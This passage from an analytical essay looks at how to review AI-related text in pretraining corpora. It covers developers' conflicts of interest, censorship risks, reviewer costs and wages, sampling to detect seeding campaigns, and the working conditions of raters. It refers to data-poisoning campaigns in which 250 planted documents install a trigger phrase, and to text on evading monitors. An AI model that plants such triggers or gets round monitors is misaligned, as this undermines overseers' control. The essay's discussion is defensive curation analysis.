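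Applying E-E-A-T could make the imbalance worse. Staff at universities and AI companies get titles, publications and press coverage through their jobs, so their writing would easily pass a test of expertise or authoritativeness. People harmed by AI systems often have only their experience. Google's rule that experience sometimes matters more than credentials would help them, but only if reviewers applied it deliberately.

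### Can developers judge their own critics?

An AI developer that screened text about AI would be judging criticism of itself. Its staff might sincerely believe that a newspaper investigation of the company's safety failures could teach a model to distrust its overseers, but they would also benefit from excluding it. The word lists in *Alignment Pretraining* would have removed every article that named OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, favourable or critical. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a commercial model filtered the same way would give users poorly informed answers about some of the world's most powerful companies.

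*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that methods for making AI safe can also be used for censorship. Filtering a training corpus is one of the hardest methods to misuse, because it requires a great deal of money and access to the whole training process. It also has the deepest effect, since a model can't repeat information missing from its corpus unless later training or the user supplies it.

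Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where companies have removed politically "problematic" text and built lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. They also cite research showing that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the available Chinese text already reflects government control. Similarly, if an AI company released a corpus without criticism of the industry, other developers who used it would inherit the gap.

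The objection is strong, but abandoning the stricter standard wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Developers already decide what goes into their training data, usually without publishing their reasons. Gururangan and colleagues argue that every quality filter involves a judgment about whose writing is valuable, so curators should document their criteria and test for unwanted exclusions. A written standard for text about AI would at least give outsiders something specific to challenge.

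Google's manual ends with a public log that, Google says, describes any changes in detail. A curator could follow this precedent by publishing a standard and a change log, although organisers of seeding campaigns would study them. But Google's log covers changes to the rules, not individual ratings. To find out whether a developer was suppressing criticism, outsiders would need a record of each removed document, with its address, its score, the rule that applied and the reason for the decision.

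Outside reviewers could then examine the text the filter removed as well as the text it kept. They could take an article about a company's safety failures, replace the company's name with a competitor's, and score it again. If the score changed noticeably, the filter would be treating the companies differently. The reviewers would have to be free to publish their findings, so copying Google's arrangement for its search raters would not be enough. Those raters work for outside vendors, but they follow Google's instructions and sign confidentiality agreements.

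Even honest reviewers might share the developer's assumptions about which text is dangerous. Ball and Hackemann therefore also want competition among models from different developers, so that no single company's choices determine what everyone can learn. Competition would help less if all the developers used the same filtered corpus.

Wrongly labeling a document would do less harm than wrongly removing it. A critical article marked as disputed would still be in the corpus, and a model could still tell a user what the article alleged. An unfair label could damage the article's credibility, so developers would also have to log labels and let outsiders review them. Labels don't help when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with detailed instructions for evading a monitor. Removal may be the only effective choice for such documents, and the case for independent review is strongest there.

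## What human review would cost

Most of the cost of human review is reading time. If N documents each get k readers, who spend m minutes on a document and earn w dollars an hour, the wages come to:

cost = N × k × (m / 60) × w

At three minutes per document and $20 an hour, each reading would cost $1. For a hypothetical corpus of ten million documents about AI, one reader per document would take 500,000 hours and cost $10 million. Three readers per document would take 1.5 million hours and cost $30 million.

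A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so reading everything once would take 250 people a year. Google's 16,000 raters could do it in just over a week if each worked 29 hours a week, the maximum in an advertisement by Welocalize, a company that recruits search raters.

### Minutes and wages

Google doesn't appear to publish how long a page rating takes. A search rater wrote in Fortune (2024) that a timer allowed a few minutes per result, "less time than it takes to do the job right". Raters of answers from Google's AI products had about five minutes per task, according to Particle News's summary of Wired's reporting. For short texts such as social media posts, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) assumed 45 seconds.

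A person reading at an ordinary pace needs roughly three minutes for 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens. That doesn't include time to look up the author or check a claim. A reviewer who researched reputation, as Google's manual requires, would take longer.

Search raters in the United States earn about $14 to $21 an hour. TELUS Digital's job advertisement *Content Reviewer* offers an estimated $14 an hour, paid by the task. ZipRecruiter's *Remote Google Quality Rater* (2026) puts the average at $19.93 in June 2026. Raters of AI products can earn more. Particle News reports hourly pay of $28 to $32 for the contractor GlobalLogic's direct hires and $18 to $22 for those who came through agencies.

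Skimming a document for 45 seconds at $14 an hour would therefore cost about 18 cents, and reading one for five minutes at $32 an hour would cost $2.67. A developer would also have to cover the vendor's recruitment, training, management and profit. Vendors rarely disclose their prices, but a 50% markup would raise the cost of the $1 reading to $1.50.

Specialists would cost even more. There is no standard fee for an AI researcher's time on this kind of work, so suppose it is $100 an hour. A specialist who spent 15 minutes on a document would cost $25, and sending just 1% of the ten million documents to specialists would add $2.5 million.

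### Reading everything

The number of documents about AI in a corpus is uncertain. The word lists that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of their main web corpus and 7.9% of the text for the final training stage. These are upper-end figures because the lists wrongly flagged a lot of text. They also seem to measure the share of text, not of documents. The share of documents is probably lower, since long documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

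The table applies the 9.3% figure to three collections of web text. The first two are the Olmo 3 corpus after deduplication and after the final selection. The third is the whole Common Crawl archive, which holds 112.7 billion page captures with at least 500 characters of usable text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The table also includes a case based on a guess that only 1% of the final Olmo selection is about AI.

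| Text to review | Documents about AI | 45 seconds at $14 an hour | 3 minutes at $20 | 5 minutes at $32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 final selection, 1% about AI | 31.5 million | $5.5 million | $31.5 million | $84 million |
| Olmo 3 final selection, 9.3% | 293 million | $51 million | $293 million | $781 million |
| Olmo 3 after removing duplicates, 9.3% | 902 million | $158 million | $902 million | $2.4 billion |
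| Common Crawl captures, 9.3% | 10.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $10.5 billion | $28 billion |

These estimates assume one reader per document. The review in the last row would not be worth paying for, because the archive contains many captures of the same pages and curators discard most of the rest. The second row is the most useful guide to what full review of a large open corpus might cost, though even its estimates differ by a factor of 15.

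Commercial corpora may be larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but several top developers no longer disclose the size of their datasets. If 9.3% of the text were about AI and each 1,000 tokens cost $1 to read, reviewing the AI text would cost about $930 million for every ten trillion tokens in the corpus.

The final training stage would cost much less to check by hand. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it contained 50 billion tokens, and the word lists flagged about 3.9 billion of them. Reading the flagged text once would cost about $3.9 million. Text from this stage can have an outsized influence on the model, so a developer with a limited budget would do well to start there.

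### Reading a random sample

Reviewers could instead read a random sample, which works well for measuring common problems. If 1% of the documents are harmful and reviewers can recognise harmful text, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Reviewing that sample would cost about $10,000.

Finding a small seeding campaign takes far more reading. Suppose 250 of the ten million documents belong to one, the number that was enough to plant a trigger phrase in the poisoning experiments. The probability that a randomly chosen document is planted is:

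p = 250 / 10,000,000 = 0.000025

The probability that it isn't is 1 − p, and the probability that a sample of n documents contains no planted ones is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that probability has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p = 120,000

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. At three minutes per document, the review would take 6,000 hours and cost $120,000, which is 1.2% of the cost of reading every document.

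But reviewers can see a planted document without recognising the campaign. A sample of this size contains, on average, three planted documents among 120,000 others. About one sample in five contains one or none, so reviewers have nothing to compare. If 20 people share the work, three planted documents will usually go to three different people, each of whom sees one ordinary-looking story or forum post and passes it.

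If a reviewer has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a planted document suspicious, the sample has to be ten times as large for a 95% chance that somebody flags one. That means reviewing 1.2 million documents, at a cost of $1.2 million. A curator who wants reviewers to see at least five planted documents, so that a pattern could emerge, needs a sample of about 366,000 documents, and someone would still have to compare the five with one another.

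A larger corpus makes the search harder if the number of planted documents stays the same. Reviewers would have to read a sample of 3.5 million of the 293 million documents in the table's second row to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 planted documents. Showing reviewers similar documents from one source together would work better than sampling. Once a reviewer has recognised one planted document, software can search the whole corpus for others like it.

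### Letting software do most of the reading

A language model can label documents for a few cents each. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* calculates that labelling 620,000 texts of about 1,000 tokens with GPT-4 would have cost $8,990 at 2024 prices, or 1.5 cents each. *LittleLearner* estimates a cost of $46 million for all of FineWeb-Edu, which has roughly 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 cents per 1,000 tokens. At these prices, a model could label the ten million documents for $145,000 to $350,000, compared with $10 million for one human reading.

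The gap has probably widened since. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman measured this on mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of judging documents may have fallen at a different rate.

Curators can save more by training a small classifier on a large model's labels, as the FineWeb-Edu team did. *Organize the Web* (2025) trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on a million labels from a cheap model, then on 80,000 from a much larger one, and used it to sort a 200-billion-token corpus by topic and format. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) trained a 500-million-parameter classifier on 104.6 million labelled documents. The classifier agreed with other annotators equally well after 12 billion and 82 billion tokens of training, so most of those labels were probably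 unnecessary.

Running a small classifier costs very little. It performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A classifier with 500 million parameters would need about 3 × 10²¹ operations to read all 3.15 billion documents in the final Olmo selection, if the documents average 1,000 tokens. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for converting operations into dollars, with assumptions about how fast a chip works in practice and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. By that formula, the classifier would cost roughly $4,000 to $18,000 to run.

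The next table shows the cost of a combined design for ten million documents about AI. It uses the hypothetical filter that flagged 585,000 documents, 90,000 of them harmful.

| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label examples | 20,000 documents, three readers each | $60,000 |
| A language model labels more examples | 1 million documents | $15,000 to $35,000 |
| A classifier reads the whole corpus | 3.15 billion documents | $4,000 to $18,000 |
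| One person checks each flagged document | 585,000 documents | $585,000 |
| Specialists decide the hardest cases | 5,000 documents at $25 | $125,000 |
| People read a random sample as a check | 120,000 documents | $120,000 |
| Total | | About $0.9 million |

This is less than a tenth of the cost of reading every document, and more than 90% of it still goes to people. If the same share of 293 million documents were flagged, the total would be about $17.5 million, nearly all of it for checking the flagged documents.

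The filter's threshold therefore affects the budget more than the price of computing does. The stricter version of the filter flagged only 169,000 documents, which would save $416,000, but it missed 20,000 harmful documents that the original caught. Finding each of those costs about $21. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much damage one harmful document does, which nobody can yet quantify.

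The design also depends on the 20,000 human labels being good enough to train and test the software. If labellers agree only moderately, as they usually do on tasks like this, a developer would probably benefit more from a clearer standard and better-trained labellers than from more labels.

### Lost text, delay and repeated work

Counting only reviewers' wages leaves out the value of the sound documents that a filter removes. Losing those documents may barely lower scores on general tests. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from a model's training data, its average score on seven ability tests, measured after later training, fell from 49% to 48%. But those tests weren't about AI, so they couldn't measure how much the model had failed to learn about it.

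Good text is also becoming scarce. According to one set of projections in the AI Index, developers will run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions. A curator who discards sound documents may then have to repeat others more often or use model-written text instead.

Review also takes time. The 250 full-time readers would need a year after the vendor had recruited, trained and tested them, and leading developers now release new models every few months. Software is much faster. *TaxCE* (2026) describes a system that works out categories for a collection of documents and processed a million of them in under ten hours, using one mid-range graphics chip and some help from a commercial model. At that speed, ten million would take about four days, although sorting documents is easier than judging them.

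A developer can reuse earlier judgments for pages that haven't changed, but the web keeps growing. If the number of documents about AI grew from ten million by a fifth each year, reading the new ones would cost $2 million in the first year. Changes to the standard would add to this cost, as would rechecking outdated accounts of AI.

Running a seeding campaign also costs much less than reviewing its output. At GPT-4's 2024 prices, generating a 1,000-token document cost about three cents, while paying a person to read it costs about a dollar. Someone who spent $300 on 10,000 documents could add $10,000 to the cost of review, and today's cheaper models make the ratio worse. This is a strong argument against relying on people to read everything that crawlers collect.

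### Raters' working conditions

Raters can earn less than the advertised hourly rate because they may not be paid while they wait for tasks. The rater in Oklahoma sometimes waited hours without pay and could not see how many tasks were coming. Someone who earns $20 an hour but waits unpaid for one hour in every four averages $15 for each hour at the computer. An earlier raise of about $1 an hour had brought many US search raters' pay to $15, according to *Better Pay for Data Workers*.

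GlobalLogic had long supplied Google with "generalist raters" for search, and in 2023 added "super raters" to evaluate AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The people who worked on the AI products, many of whom had advanced degrees, edited, rewrote and tested answers from the chatbot Gemini and from AI Overviews.

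Fortune (2025) reported in February on a complaint that workers on the project had been illegally silenced. Levario, who led tasks for a team of super raters, had circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a new policy on "social spaces". The Alphabet Workers Union said Alphabet should make sure its vendors respect workers' legal rights.

That summer, GlobalLogic and other staffing companies dismissed more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products. The workers said they had no warning and alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). At least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes. Google said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were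 responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic gave no detailed public response.

Particle News also reported that internal documents seen by Wired showed efforts to automate the rating using data the human raters had produced. The workers feared they were training their own replacements. The combined design for text about AI would similarly train a classifier on people's labels and then have it take over most of their work.

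Reviewers would also spend more of their day on harmful text under this design, because a much larger share of flagged documents than of randomly sampled ones would be harmful. Most harmful text about AI is probably less distressing than the violent material that social media moderators see, but some of it could describe suicides after conversations with chatbots. The other flagged documents would be tedious to review, and people make more mistakes when they are tired.

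Better conditions for reviewers would be affordable if people read only part of the text. Giving reviewers ten minutes for each flagged document and paying them $32 an hour would raise the cost of reviewing those documents from $585,000 to about $3.1 million. The same change for all ten million documents would raise the cost from $10 million to $53 million.

### Review and the cost of training a model

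Developers disclose little about what their leading models cost to train, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch data in which the most expensive known training runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

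In Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of training a leading model much higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion. His remark came with no published calculation, and the figure may include more than the final training run.

| Review of text about AI | Cost | Share of Grok 4's estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 120,000 documents | $0.12 million | 0.02% |
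| Combined design, 10 million documents | $0.9 million | 0.2% |
| One reading of 10 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Combined design, 293 million documents | $17.5 million | 4% |
| One reading of 293 million | $293 million | 60% |
| Three readings of 293 million | $879 million | 179% |

The final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs for models it released. Having people read each of 293 million documents once would cost about 6% of that $5 billion. A developer could also use the reviewed text to train several models.

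Spending has risen a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, $10 million equals a little over two hours of this spending, and $293 million equals less than three days. A company of this size could afford almost any of these reviews, so it should decide mainly based on whether the review would make its models better or safer.

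Smaller developers can afford much less human review. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025. Paying people to read ten million documents once would have added 7% to that, and reading 293 million once would have cost twice as much as the computing. For a developer like this, the practical choices are a random sample, the combined design, or published labels that someone else paid for.
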